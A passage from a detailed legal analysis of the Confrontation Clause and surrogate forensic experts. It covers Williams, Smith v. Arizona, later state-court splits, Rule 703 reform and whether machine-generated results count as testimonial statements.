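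The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that judgment in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012), but no majority agreed on the reason. Alito, joined by Roberts, Kennedy and Breyer, agreed with the Illinois court that Cellmark's finding served only to show how Lambatos had reached her view. The four also considered the report non-testimonial. According to *Supreme Court Decides Williams v. Illinois*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, they reasoned that Cellmark did not know whose profile it was producing and so could not fabricate a result to implicate a particular person.

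That is a good answer to the fear that a laboratory might frame a suspect, but an honest analyst can still mix up samples. Kagan (2012) opened her dissent in *Williams v. Illinois* with a California rape case in which this happened at Cellmark itself. An analyst testified at a preliminary hearing that DNA on a bloody sweatshirt matched the defendant, John Kocak. After cross-examination, she realised that her report had switched the reference samples from Kocak and the victim, and that the DNA on the sweatshirt was the victim's.

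Scalia, Ginsburg and Sotomayor joined Kagan's dissent. Thomas agreed with the four dissenters that Lambatos had relayed Cellmark's finding for its truth, so a majority rejected the reasoning on which the Illinois court had relied. Williams still lost, because Thomas thought the report too informal to be testimonial and voted to uphold the conviction on that ground.

After *Williams*, courts in California, Delaware, Maryland and Massachusetts followed the five justices who had rejected the "basis" argument, but Maine's and Tennessee's highest courts and a federal appeals court accepted it. Jeffrey Fisher, who had argued Bullcoming's appeal, was therefore too optimistic when he concluded in SCOTUSblog's *The holdings and implications of Williams v. Illinois* that the Clause now prohibited prosecutors from introducing testimonial statements through experts in this way.

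### What Rast did and what Longoni told the jury

Arizona's courts also accepted the argument. In December 2019, officers searched a property in Yuma County and found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large amount of drugs. They sent the seized items to the state's crime laboratory with a request that named Smith, listed the charges and noted that a trial date had been set. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst there, discussed with prosecutors which items to examine and ran the tests.

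Rast produced two documents on the laboratory's letterhead. Her typed notes described each of eight items and gave its weight, the tests she ran, their results and her conclusion. They also recorded whether she had first run a "blank", a check that the equipment was free of contamination. Her signed report, a two-page summary of the findings, identified methamphetamine in four of the items, marijuana in three and cannabis in one (Arizona law treats the last two separately).

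Rast left the laboratory before the trial, for reasons nobody explained. Three weeks before it began, prosecutors replaced her as a witness with Greggory Longoni, whom they called a "substitute expert". Longoni worked at the same laboratory but had no connection with the case. The prosecutors told the court that he would give "an independent opinion" on Rast's testing, and that they expected him to reach the same conclusion as she had.

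Longoni prepared by reading Rast's notes and report, and the prosecutor asked him about four of the eight items. For Item 26, he told the jury that Rast had followed the laboratory's practices and had used a microscope and a chemical colour test. The prosecutor asked whether there had been a blank, and he answered, "According to the notes, yes." The prosecutor then asked whether Longoni could use his training, the laboratory's procedures and Rast's notes to form an independent opinion on what the item was. Longoni said he could, and that it was a usable quantity of marijuana. He gave similar answers about the other three items. The jury convicted Smith, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

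The word "independent" could have led the jurors to think that two chemists had examined the drugs and agreed, when only Rast had examined them. Longoni's review might have caught a mistake in her reasoning, such as reporting marijuana when her notes recorded a negative test, but not a contaminated sample or an invented test, because neither would have shown in her notes. He was a relayer of the facts in those notes, although he was presented to the jury as a second producer.

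### Kagan's argument

All nine justices voted to vacate the Arizona court's judgment, and seven agreed on the central reasoning. Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson joined in full and Thomas and Gorsuch in most parts. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Longoni's opinions rested on Rast's statements that she had run certain tests in a certain way and got certain results.
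2. Those statements supported his opinions only if they were true. If Rast had lied about the tests, his opinions "would have counted for nothing".
3. A prosecutor who offers a statement to support an opinion, when it can give that support only by being true, offers the statement for its truth.
4. Rast's statements therefore came into evidence for their truth. If they were also testimonial, the Clause barred them.

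Arizona denied the third step. It argued that the jury heard about Rast's work only to understand how Longoni had reasoned, a purpose that the state's version of Rule 703 allows. Kagan replied that evidence rules do not determine the scope of a constitutional right. A long-established rule might help show what the Clause originally meant, but Rule 703 dates from the late twentieth century, and its drafters knew it departed from earlier practice.

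She did accept that a statement can be used for a purpose that does not depend on its truth, and gave *Tennessee v. Street* (1985) as an example. Street, who was on trial for murder, claimed that a sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. The prosecution introduced the accomplice's confession to show how much it differed from Street's. The comparison served that purpose whether or not the accomplice's confession was true.

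Arizona's argument is stronger if we separate an expert's reasoning from the facts it relies on. Jurors can judge whether Longoni read Rast's notes properly, and whether marijuana would produce the results they describe, without deciding whether the notes are accurate. But this tells them only that Item 26 was marijuana if the notes were right, and Longoni testified without that condition that it was marijuana. To accept his opinion, jurors also had to believe the notes, so the prosecution used Rast's statements for more than explaining Longoni's reasoning.

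Kagan's reasoning also applies to much ordinary expert testimony. A chemist who relies on a textbook's account of how a compound reacts also uses it for its truth. Kagan avoided barring the textbook by turning to the Clause's other requirement, that a statement be testimonial. Books, journals and scientific studies are generally not written as evidence for a prosecution, so they are not testimonial. Much therefore depends on which statements count as testimonial.

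She added that accepting Arizona's position would make *Melendez-Diaz* and *Bullcoming* "a dead letter". Any trained analyst, however little they had to do with the case, could present any laboratory report by reading it and stating an independent opinion that matched it. New Mexico had not claimed that Razatos had an independent opinion about Bullcoming's blood. If Arizona was right, New Mexico could have avoided the ruling against it by having Razatos state one.

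Under the decision, Longoni could still describe from personal knowledge how the laboratory usually tested substances and kept track of them, as he did in another part of his testimony. He could also answer a hypothetical question about what would follow if particular tests had given particular results, but the prosecution would then have to prove separately that somebody had run those tests and got those results.

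### The separate opinions and possible replies

Thomas agreed that Longoni had relayed Rast's statements for their truth, but repeated his view that the Clause covers only formal materials such as affidavits, depositions and confessions. He would have told the Arizona court to consider how solemn Rast's statements were, not their main purpose. He bases this test on the abuse he believes the Clause was meant to prevent, which was the use of examinations conducted without the defendant in sixteenth-century England.

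A test of formality is easy to apply but also easy to evade. A laboratory could stop certifying its reports and send prosecutors the same findings as unsigned notes. In *Bullcoming*, the majority had already refused to exempt a report from the Confrontation Clause just because it was unsworn. Thomas anticipated part of this objection by saying that the Clause also covers informal statements used to evade the formal process, though a court applying that exception would have to consider why someone made the statement informally.

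Gorsuch had the opposite worry, that a test based on a statement's "primary purpose" might make the right too narrow. He suggested that a "witness" might be anybody who furnishes evidence. He also thought the test confusing, because the purpose could be the speaker's, the government's in obtaining the statement, or the one an outside observer would see. The test also includes no method for choosing the primary purpose when there are several. He declined to join the part of Kagan's opinion that discussed it.

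Kagan could reply that the Court had used the test since *Davis v. Washington* (2006) and that Smith's appeal did not require a new one. Her own argument also needs some such limit. If everyone who supplied a fact were a witness, prosecutors whose expert relied on a published study might have to call its authors to testify. Still, the majority did not answer Gorsuch's question about whose purpose counts. The question matters for an analyst like Rast, who may have written her notes for her own use, though at a prosecutor's request.

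Alito, joined by Roberts, agreed only with the result. He accused the majority of inflicting a "needless, unwarranted, and crippling wound on modern evidence law". His main historical complaint was about hypothetical questions, which courts once generally required experts to answer. In the trial of Charles Guiteau for murdering President Garfield, the defence asked a psychiatric witness to assume a long list of facts, including hereditary insanity and a belief in divine orders, and then to say whether Guiteau was sane. In a later California case, one hypothetical filled 83 transcript pages. Lawyers used these questions to rehearse their closing speeches, and the federal rules dropped the requirement more than fifty years ago.

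That history is a good reason not to require hypothetical questions, but Kagan offered them only as one example of permissible testimony. Her rule also does not affect civil experts or prosecution experts who rely on non-testimonial material. Alito's argument that some prosecutions will become more awkward is stronger. A prosecutor whose analyst is unavailable may now have to find another way to prove what happened in the laboratory, and sometimes there will be none.

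His legal objection was that judges can tell jurors to use basis evidence only to evaluate the expert's opinion. The Court usually assumes that jurors obey such instructions. It did so in *Samia v. United States* (2023), where the prosecution used one defendant's confession, which mentioned an "other person". The judge told the jury to consider it only against the man who had confessed, and the Court upheld his co-defendant's conviction.

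The best reply is that the jurors in *Samia* could use the confession for its permitted purpose without using it for the forbidden one. In *Smith*, even a juror determined to obey a limiting instruction could not have decided whether to believe Longoni's opinion about Item 26 without also deciding whether to believe Rast's notes.

Alito was closer to the majority on Longoni's actual testimony than his language suggests. He thought Longoni could properly have said that, based on the information in Rast's notes, the items contained drugs. But Longoni had no personal knowledge that Rast ran the tests, that she ran them correctly or that the items came from Smith. Alito thought Longoni had also broken the ordinary hearsay rules by asserting some of these things as fact.

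### What the Court left open

The Court did not decide whether Rast's statements were testimonial. Smith's petition had assumed that they were, and the Arizona Court of Appeals had not ruled on the point because it thought the statements were not offered for their truth. Kagan sent the question back to that court, along with a dispute over whether Arizona had lost the right to argue it by not raising it earlier. The Court had agreed with Smith that the statements were offered for their truth, but his appeal was still undecided.

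She said the Arizona court would first have to identify which statements Longoni had relayed. The state said that he had used only the notes, even where he spoke of a "report", while Smith said that he had relied on both the notes and the report. The court would then have to ask why Rast had made each record. Analysts sometimes write notes to remind themselves of something, to satisfy an accrediting body or to let colleagues check the quality of their work, and such records would not be testimonial.

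The signed report looks testimonial under the majority's approach because Rast wrote it for a prosecution that already had a named defendant and a trial date. The notes are harder to classify. The same facts suggest she wrote them with the trial in mind, but a laboratory might require identical notes even if no case ever went to court. If such notes are not testimonial, a surrogate could relay their contents without violating the Confrontation Clause, though the hearsay rules might exclude them.

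In *State v. Kerr* (2025), a different defendant's appeal to the Arizona Court of Appeals, the witness described a "team approach" in which she sometimes took over laboratory work partway through. The judges thought this might raise a new issue, but the state neither asked them to distinguish *Smith* nor argued that the statements were non-testimonial.

### Franklin and the doubts about Crawford

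All four decisions depend on *Crawford*'s interpretation of the Clause, which Alito (2025) has said the Court should reconsider "in an appropriate case". He wrote this in *Franklin v. New York*, while agreeing with the Court's decision in March 2025 not to hear Cid Franklin's appeal. Howe (2025) reports that the appeal raised the question of whether a statement to an agency that makes bail recommendations is testimonial.

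Alito argued that the results of *Crawford* conflict with the common-law rules in force when the country adopted the Sixth Amendment, and that the Court's understanding of "witness" in the Clause does not fit the word's meaning elsewhere in the Constitution. He also called the results "unpredictable and inconsistent" in practice, and the split after *Williams* supports that description. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law professors' blog, reports that Scalia named *Crawford* without hesitating when asked which of his opinions made him proudest.

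Gorsuch also suggested in *Franklin* that the Court might revisit its confrontation cases. This does not mean he and Alito want the same change, because in *Smith* Gorsuch had worried that the Court was protecting too few defendants. Their statements did not change the law. But if the Court eventually decided that only people who testify at trial are "witnesses", defendants would probably lose the constitutional basis for demanding that the absent analyst testify. They could still invoke the hearsay rules, which Alito believed Longoni had broken.

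### A rule about the route to the jury

The Supreme Court did not find in any of the four cases that the laboratory's result was wrong. Bullcoming may well have been as drunk as Caylor's report indicated, and Smith's shed may have contained what Rast identified. In *Melendez-Diaz* and *Bullcoming*, the justices expressly took no position on whether the error was harmless. A violation of the Clause is harmless, and the conviction can stand, if the other evidence was strong enough.

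The rule concerns how a conclusion reaches the jury. If Razatos had retested Bullcoming's blood, he could constitutionally have reported the same 0.21 grams, because he could have answered questions about his own test. But the rule does not guarantee a correct result. If Rast had testified and nobody had asked about a mistake she had made, the Confrontation Clause would not have kept that mistake from the jury.

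## When a second expert's opinion counts as independent

Many prosecution experts do more than Longoni, who only read Rast's papers, but do not repeat the test themselves. They may check a colleague's file before the laboratory releases it, or interpret readings from an instrument that somebody else ran. The Supreme Court did not say in *Smith* how much of this work makes an opinion independent, and lower courts have since disagreed. Their disagreement matters only when the absent analyst's statements are testimonial.

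### Reading out a report or agreeing with it

A witness who reads out an absent analyst's testimonial report adds nothing to the analysis, and the Confrontation Clause plainly bars such testimony. Appeals courts still have to correct trial courts that allow it. In *Commonwealth v. Walker* (2026), a trial court admitted reports of sexual-assault examinations without testimony from the nurses who wrote them. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to confront the nurses.

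Agreeing with a report after reviewing it is only slightly better. In *People v. Holmes* (2025), an Illinois case, the analyst who had identified a substance as cannabis had died before trial. A "peer reviewer" testified to both his conclusion and her own, and the appeals court found a violation. Both cases come from Liesa Richter's survey of decisions applying *Smith*, in the agenda book for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026). She found 88 decisions citing *Smith* in about six months. The North Carolina Court of Appeals had already applied it in *State v. Clark* (2024) and found a violation where a substitute analyst identified drugs from an absent colleague's tests.

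### Supervisors and technical reviewers

Many laboratories have a second analyst check the file before a report goes out, a step called technical review. Unlike Longoni, a technical reviewer takes part before the trial and can stop the report. She can explain why the laboratory released the report, but she usually has not seen the test.

Mississippi's Supreme Court decided in *Busby v. State* (2025) that this role was enough. The reviewer, Cothern, had co-signed a report identifying methamphetamine, although she had never seen or handled the substance. The majority called her "intimately involved" and read *Smith* as a ruling about substitutes with no such role. Three justices disagreed and accepted the result only because they thought the error was harmless. They listed facts that Cothern could have learned only from the absent analyst, including the substance's weight and that it had turned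 blue in a chemical test.

Washington's Court of Appeals was stricter in *State v. Dodson* (2026). The witness, Andrew Gingras, had reviewed the case when the laboratory first tested the defendant's blood, done some of the testing himself and written the final report. A colleague, Kelly Daniel, had done most of the testing. The court found a violation because Gingras relied on Daniel's notes as evidence that Daniel had followed the standard protocol.

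So Gingras, who had done some of the laboratory work, should not have given his opinion, while Cothern, who had done none, could give hers. Mississippi's judges asked how closely the witness had been involved in producing the report, while Washington's asked whether the opinion depended on something that only the absent colleague knew. Washington's question fits Kagan's reasoning in *Smith* better, because her argument depended on whether the absent analyst's statements had to be true for the opinion to have any value. But the Mississippi majority had a point, because a reviewer can answer for her own checks and for the decision to release a result, which a stranger to the case cannot do.

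Courts can stretch the idea of involvement a long way. In *State v. Shea* (2024), the Minnesota Court of Appeals described a technical reviewer of DNA results as "directly involved" in the case. Sharp objects that if a lawyer had asked the reviewer whether the first analyst followed the laboratory's procedures, she would have had to take that analyst's word for it, as Longoni took Rast's. In *State v. McElveen* (2024), a Louisiana court called a reviewer "a participant in the process" because he had checked the records of every step. By that standard, anyone who reads the file thoroughly enough could count as a participant in the test, even months after it finished.

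### Interpreting another analyst's raw data

Raw data are an instrument's readings before anyone has interpreted them, such as a graph whose peaks correspond to the compounds in a blood sample. An expert who works from the graph uses her own judgement. She can explain why a peak indicates methamphetamine and not a similar compound, and she may notice if the first analyst misread it.

Texas courts have accepted this kind of testimony. In *Davis v. State* (2025), one person put the defendant's blood into a clean tube, a second performed the chemical extraction, a third retrieved the data after the machine ran overnight, and a fourth checked that the batch passed its quality tests. The witness, Anderson, did none of the hands-on work. He examined the data, could have asked for a repeat test, and wrote the final report. The appeals court allowed his opinion because he had analysed the data himself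 and the prosecution had not offered reports by the absent analysts.

Anderson could defend his reading of the graph, but the graph showed only what was in the tube. He relied on other people's word that the tube held this defendant's blood and that they had prepared it properly. Richter makes a similar criticism of *State v. Robinson* (2026), in which the North Carolina Court of Appeals allowed an expert to interpret drug tests that other chemists had run. The court reasoned that a machine had produced the results without the chemists' judgement, but Richter replies that the expert still had to rely on what the chemists said about handling the samples and running the tests. In *State v. Creighton* (2025), the same court had found a violation, though a harmless one, where a substitute relied on an absent analyst's statements in a blood-alcohol report.

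"Raw data" is also a vague label. The Michigan Court of Appeals sent *People v. Peterson* (2024) back to the trial court partly because it could not tell what the parties meant by "raw data", "raw numbers" and "notes" in a dispute over a DNA profile. Sharp imagines a police officer who, after a fatal crash, writes down an estimate of the car's speed. A consultant later testifies to the speed from those notes alone. The officer's estimate is a person's conclusion, but a court that followed the Texas approach might call it raw data and treat the consultant's opinion as independent.

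### Hypothetical questions and repeat tests

*Smith* expressly permits hypothetical questions. In the powder case, the prosecutor could ask B what a substance would be if an instrument produced a particular graph, and B could answer that it would be cocaine. B can defend that answer without having worked on this powder, because he asserts only that this kind of graph indicates cocaine. An opinion's independence therefore depends less on how much work the witness did than on whether he can defend everything he claims. But B's answer proves nothing about the defendant if only A can establish that the powder from the defendant's car produced the graph.

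Repeating the test is the safest course. In *United States v. Moore* (2024), a federal judge in Ohio refused to exclude a substitute who had retested the same sample, and Sharp considers retesting the practice most likely to survive a constitutional challenge. But the substitute's knowledge begins when she receives the sample. If somebody swapped two samples before the first test, the second test will repeat the error, so the prosecution needs other evidence of where the sample came from. Retesting is also sometimes impossible because none of the sample is left.

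### Telling the jury or relying in silence

Suppose B relies on A's report to conclude that the powder is cocaine, then gives the jury that opinion without mentioning A or what the report said. Richter calls this reliance without disclosure. Courts are divided over whether *Smith* forbids it.

Kagan's wording in *Smith* supports the narrower reading, that the decision does not cover an expert who silently relies on an absent analyst's statements. She wrote repeatedly of an expert who "conveys" or "relays" such statements, and Longoni had taken the jury through Rast's work item by item. The Texas court in *Davis* relied on this distinction when the defendant complained that Anderson had used the absent analysts' notes. It answered that Anderson never testified to the notes' contents, so the trial court had not admitted any statement by those analysts. Nevada's Supreme Court also said, in *Matadamas-Serrano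 v. State* (2026), that *Smith* concerns the basis for an expert's opinion and not the opinion itself. But it found that the expert had not depended on the truth of the original autopsy report, so the decision does not show that Nevada would allow silent reliance.

Massachusetts follows the broader reading. In *Commonwealth v. Lujan* (2025), an analyst named Waite testified that swabs had tested positive in a screening test performed by a colleague, Kronin. The appeals court found a violation because Waite could say this only by accepting Kronin's notes and reports as true. The Washington court in *Dodson* likewise rejected the state's argument that there was no violation because the jury never heard the absent analyst's statements.

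The narrower reading lets a prosecutor avoid a violation by having the expert tell the jury less. Longoni could have left out every reference to Rast's tests and announced the same four conclusions, and the jurors would have had even less reason to suspect that someone else had done the work. His opinions would have depended just as much on Rast's honesty and care. If the purpose is to let the defendant question the person whose statements the case depends on, the broader reading serves it better.

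It could also exclude much evidence that doesn't come from laboratories. Before *Smith*, federal appeals courts let police officers testify as experts on gangs and drug dealing even if much of what they knew came from informants. In *United States v. Rios* (2016), for example, an officer's account of a gang's organisation drew largely on jail conversations and interviews with former members. The court found no violation to the extent that he did not repeat their statements to the jury. A general picture built from many conversations may still be sound if one informant lied, whereas an opinion that a particular powder is cocaine loses its basis if the only person who tested it lied. Courts could treat the two differently by asking whether the opinion would lose its basis if an identifiable testimonial statement were false, though this would be hard to apply to an officer who relied heavily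 on one informant.

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the Committee, wrote that the majority rule "appears to be" that *Smith* prohibits reliance as well as disclosure. He gave no count of the cases, and Richter described an "active split of authority".

### Johns v. Georgia

The Supreme Court had an opportunity to settle much of this in *Johns v. Georgia*. In November 2022, Atlanta police found James Cason dead in his apartment and arrested George Johns within an hour of the emergency call. Aiken, a pathologist who lived in Washington State and worked for the county on a temporary contract, performed the autopsy. At trial, the prosecution said Aiken was unavailable because of where she lived, and called Karen Sullivan, the county's chief medical examiner. Sullivan had never seen the body, but she had read Aiken's report and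 an investigator's information about the case and looked at the autopsy photographs.

The prosecutor accepted that he could not put Aiken's report into evidence through Sullivan, so he asked for her own expert testimony instead. Johns's lawyers, Richard Simpson and colleagues, argue in the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that Sullivan recited the report anyway. She told the jury Cason's height and weight, listed the samples taken from his body, and described his wounds in more detail than the photographs showed. Georgia's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in August 2025, relying on a pre-*Smith* rule that allows a second expert to give an independent opinion on the facts in an autopsy report.

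The photographs put Sullivan in a stronger position than Longoni, because she could see the wounds and defend her own conclusions about them. But a photograph doesn't show a body's weight, and for such details she had to rely on Aiken. The Southern Center for Human Rights, a nonprofit law office in Atlanta that supported Johns, argued that autopsies are full of judgement calls and that questioning a surrogate cannot expose the original expert's mistakes. An autopsy also can't be repeated, because it disrupts the body's anatomy and the tissue decays. This makes the first pathologist's testimony more valuable to the defence, but it also means the prosecution can't replace her findings if she dies before the trial.

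Johns asked the Court whether a surrogate's "oral recitation of testimonial hearsay from an unadmitted autopsy report" violates the Clause. The Office of the Georgia Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) instead framed the question around a pathologist's independent testimony. The choice of description nearly decides the case, because *Smith* applies directly if Sullivan recited Aiken's findings, while there is much less to object to if her opinion was independent.

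Georgia at first waived its right to respond to the petition. The Court asked for a response in January 2026 and denied the petition on April 20, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *George Sharrod Johns, Petitioner v. Georgia* (2025). The denial left the conviction in place, but it set no precedent and did not endorse the Georgia court's reasoning. The state had also argued that Johns had not properly preserved his objection, which could have given the justices a reason to deny the petition whatever they thought of Sullivan's testimony.

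Two Mississippi defendants brought related questions to the Court the same year. Jeffrey Busby challenged the testimony of the technical reviewer in his case. Damian Buck, in a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed by the Office of the State Public Defender, asked about a surrogate pathologist who had neither performed nor observed the autopsy.

### The conflict with Rule 703

Furman writes that if *Smith* bars only disclosure, it will have little or no effect on federal practice, because Rule 703 already keeps most inadmissible basis evidence from the jury. If *Smith* also bars reliance, the rule permits prosecution experts to do something the Constitution forbids. The Constitution would prevail, but a lawyer who read only the rule would not know about the conflict.

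Richter drafted an extra sentence for Rule 703 as a warning. Under it, an expert in a criminal case could not "rely upon or disclose inadmissible facts or data" when doing so would violate a defendant's constitutional rights. Richter deliberately left open when that would be, so the sentence would remain correct however the Supreme Court resolved the split, and even if the Court replaced *Crawford*. For the same reason, it would not help a judge decide whether B could testify.

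Some states have more definite rules:

- Virginia generally requires expert opinions in criminal cases to rest on facts that the expert observed or that are already in evidence, but gives civil experts the same freedom as the federal rule.
- Minnesota lets experts rely on inadmissible material in criminal cases but does not let them disclose it when the side that called them is asking the questions.
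- California lets the opposing party call the person whose opinion or statement the expert relied on, and question that person as if on cross-examination.

Richter thought Virginia's rule too restrictive for the federal courts because it would exclude even non-testimonial material that was not in evidence. Minnesota's rule would need another amendment if the Supreme Court ruled that silent reliance was unconstitutional. California's rule comes closest to solving the practical problem because it directs questions to the person who knows the answers. Richter thought that requiring such questioning would satisfy the Confrontation Clause but drastically curtail expert testimony. California's rule does not require it. The rule leaves the opponent to call the absent person, and *Melendez-Diaz* held that prosecutors cannot shift that task to the defendant.

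On May 7, 2026, the Committee voted to table any amendment to Rule 703. Furman explained that the Supreme Court would probably resolve the question soon because it was still live and important. This prediction may be optimistic, since the Court had declined to hear *Johns* less than three weeks earlier. Still, the Committee could not have settled the constitutional question by rewriting an evidence rule.

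### Laboratory teams

In *Smith*, one absent analyst had done all the testing. Many laboratories instead divide the work into steps, as the National Institute of Justice, a research agency in the US Justice Department, recommends. Sharp cites an estimate that fourteen to thirty people may contribute to the forensic work on a single case. The laboratory in *Gourley v. State* (2025), another Texas case, employed more than 200 scientists, each with a particular job. If several analysts write testimonial notes and the prosecution uses all the notes for their truth, the defendant may be entitled to question every writer.

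An Ohio appeals court moved in that direction in *State v. Hale* (2024). Two DNA analysts had drawn the final conclusions and written the reports, but they had not been in the laboratory when their colleagues tested the evidence. The court accepted that the two had not merely parroted anyone else's conclusions, but it found that they had relied on the truth of their colleagues' statements in two ways. They told the jury which procedures and precautions the laboratory had followed, although they had not seen the work done, and they based their conclusions on the test data. The court held that the defendant had a right to cross-examine the analysts who had handled and tested the evidence. Sharp expects other courts to reach the same result in similar cases.

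Under *Melendez-Diaz*, prosecutors need not call everyone who handled the evidence, because gaps in the chain of custody (the record of who held an item and when) normally affect how much weight the evidence deserves, not whether the jury may hear it. They probably need not call a clerk who moves a sealed box from one shelf to another. It is less clear whether they must call the person in *Davis* who put the blood into a clean tube. That person only moved it from one container to another, but could have mixed up two people's blood while doing so.

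A prosecutor could bring the whole team to court, but they would have to travel and would miss time running other tests. Or the laboratory could give each sample to one analyst, who could then answer for every step. Sharp points out that this assumes each analyst has all the necessary skills, and that it may remove colleagues' checks. Massachusetts had to dismiss nearly 20,000 drug cases because one state chemist had routinely falsified results. Dividing the work can make that kind of fraud harder, but it also spreads the knowledge a cross-examiner needs across many people.

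A laboratory could also have the future witness watch the steps where a mistake would change the result. Sharp observes that someone who writes the final report cannot verify how colleagues handled a sample unless they watched the testing in person. The witness could then describe those steps from memory, although watching takes up much of the time that dividing the work was meant to save.

### Cost, and laws that make the defence ask

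Requiring analysts to testify takes time they could spend on testing, so other defendants and victims wait longer for results. Forensic organisations told the Supreme Court in *Smith* that the average American drug-chemistry laboratory had a backlog of 1,862 cases in 2019 and took sixty days to report a result, figures that Sharp repeats. An analyst in a large state may drive for hours to a courthouse and wait all day to answer a few questions, even when nobody disputes that the substance was cocaine.

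Notice-and-demand statutes reduce this cost by separating the right to question an analyst from the assumption that every defendant wants to use it. A typical one works as follows:

1. The prosecution notifies the defence before the trial that it intends to use a report without calling the analyst.
2. The defence has a fixed period in which to demand that the analyst testify.
3. If the defence makes the demand, the prosecution must produce the analyst or find another lawful way to prove the result.
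4. If the deadline passes without a demand, the defendant loses the right to object on confrontation grounds, and the court may admit the report.

Scalia approved of such laws in *Melendez-Diaz*. They require the defendant only to say that he wants the analyst there, not to summon her himself.

Defendants often have good reasons not to ask for the analyst to testify. A man who says the drugs belonged to his flatmate gains nothing from having a chemist explain to the jury how she identified them. Sharp notes that defendants frequently stipulate, or formally agree, to accept laboratory reports or the chain of custody. In one federal case in Kentucky, a defendant seems to have done so to prevent a delay the government wanted. The Michigan figures that Ginsburg cited in *Bullcoming* suggest that the burden of testifying is usually much smaller than the number of reports implies.

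Team testing could change these incentives, because a defendant who can demand ten analysts instead of one has a stronger bargaining position, even if he doesn't doubt their work. Sharp warns that if many defendants refused to stipulate, they could strain overburdened laboratories and influence which cases prosecutors bring. A notice-and-demand statute does not prevent this, but it means the demand comes early, while the laboratory may still be able to find a former employee or have somebody repeat the test. The statute helps less if the only pathologist who saw the body has died, since the defence can still insist on its right and the prosecution may have to do without her findings.

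When a defendant knowingly lets the deadline pass, the court can admit the report without anyone laundering responsibility, because he chose not to question the analyst. It is less of a choice if his lawyer overlooks the notice or does not understand what the report leaves out. The deadline still applies, and the jury may then hear a result that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

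## Whether a machine's output is a witness's statement

Suppose the state laboratory replaces analyst A with software. A technician puts some of the powder from the man's car into an instrument, types in a sample number and starts the test. The software compares the instrument's measurements with a library of known substances and prints "cocaine". The technician moves away before the trial, so the prosecutor gives the printout to B, who tells the jury that the powder is cocaine.

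B still relays the conclusion, but the software now produces it. He knows no more about this powder than he did when he had A's report. But the prevailing view in American courts is that only people make statements. On that view, the word "cocaine" on the printout is nobody's statement, so B is not a surrogate for an absent witness when he repeats it. He may still be a surrogate for the technician, who typed the number that links the result to the car. Replacing A with a machine can therefore remove the defendant's constitutional objection to the chemical analysis, even though it leaves the defendant fewer people to question about it.

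### The rule that only people make statements

Judge Niemeyer (2007), in *United States v. Washington*, gave the reasoning that later courts adopted. In January 2004 a park police officer stopped Dwonne Washington's car and smelled the drug PCP. Three technicians at a military laboratory tested Washington's blood on machines that printed about 20 pages of data and graphs. The technicians did not testify, but their director, Barry Levine, who never saw the blood, interpreted the printouts and testified that the blood contained alcohol and PCP.

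Washington argued that Levine was repeating the technicians' statements. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. Niemeyer reasoned that the technicians had no statements of their own to make about PCP, because they, like Levine, could have learned of it only from the printout. The printout was not hearsay either, since the federal rules define a statement as an assertion by a person. It was also not testimonial, because it described the blood's condition at the time of the test and the machine could not distinguish a police sample from a hospital one.

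Judge Michael, dissenting, answered that last point well. The police wanted to know what was in the blood so that they could prove Washington had been intoxicated on the road, which is a past event. Michael also attributed the results to the technicians, because they calibrate the instrument, draw off the right amount of blood, insert it without contaminating it, monitor the test, annotate the results and sign the report. Even the government had conceded at trial that the results were hearsay, and had relied on the exception for business records.

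Niemeyer replied that a typewriter transmits what its operator wants to say, whereas a chromatograph produces information that its operator does not have. This is convincing about who found the PCP, but it does not cover what the technicians did know, such as whose blood they had inserted and whether they had calibrated the machine. Niemeyer treated these as matters of authentication, the requirement that a party show that an item of evidence is what the party claims it is, and pointed out that Washington had not raised them. He added that Washington could have summoned the technicians if he had wanted to question them about their set-up. Two years later the Supreme Court rejected that last argument in *Melendez-Diaz*.

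The facts of Easterbrook (2008), in *United States v. Moon*, are the closest to the powder example. Ragnar Olson, a government chemist, tested suspected cocaine but left for law school three weeks before the trial. His colleague James DeFrancesco testified instead, using the instruments' output and Olson's report and notes. Easterbrook wrote for the Seventh Circuit that the report's conclusion that the substance was cocaine was testimonial, and that the trial court would have had to exclude it if the defendants had objected. The report's instrument readings were not statements, so DeFrancesco could interpret them and reach his own conclusion.

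Easterbrook asked how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph. That question does not settle the matter, because under *Crawford* a dead analyst's testimonial statements are normally kept out precisely because nobody can cross-examine her. Easterbrook also thought that lawyers could ask the expert on the stand whether the laboratory had done the work properly. But DeFrancesco could answer only from Olson's notes, from which he had concluded that Olson prepared the samples and ran the tests correctly. After *Smith*, a court would have to ask whether the prosecution was using those notes for their truth. The idea that machine readings are not statements survives *Smith*, but the approval of DeFrancesco's whole opinion may not.

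The theory is stronger when nobody prepares a sample. In *United States v. Lamons*, Tjoflat (2008), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, considered a telephone company's records. A week after the September 11 attacks, a man phoned an Atlanta airport gate and said that everyone on a flight to Boston was going to die. The records showed ten calls to the airline in about twenty minutes from the mobile phone of Turhan Lamons, a flight attendant due to work on that flight. Tjoflat held that the records were not a person's statements because no human had intervened when the system logged the calls. Tjoflat reasoned that any error in them would be mechanical, not a lie, and that authentication was a better way to find it than questioning an operator.

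Tjoflat conceded that, strictly speaking, no output is wholly machine-made, because people design and build every machine. He described a spectrum, with the phone records at one end and his own judicial opinion, typed on a word processor, at the other. He expressed no view on where scientific reports belong.

The defendant in *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, charged with illegally re-entering the United States, said that border agents had crossed into Mexico by mistake and arrested him there. An agent had recorded the position on a GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border. Kozinski (2015) wrote that the tack would be hearsay, like an X on a treasure map, if a person had placed and labelled it by hand, but not if the program had placed it after somebody typed in the coordinates. The Ninth Circuit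 judges typed in the coordinates themselves and got an identical tack.

The coordinates still came from a person, but the agent who recorded them testified, and the defence questioned her about their accuracy. In *Moon*, by contrast, nobody could question the person who had prepared the samples.

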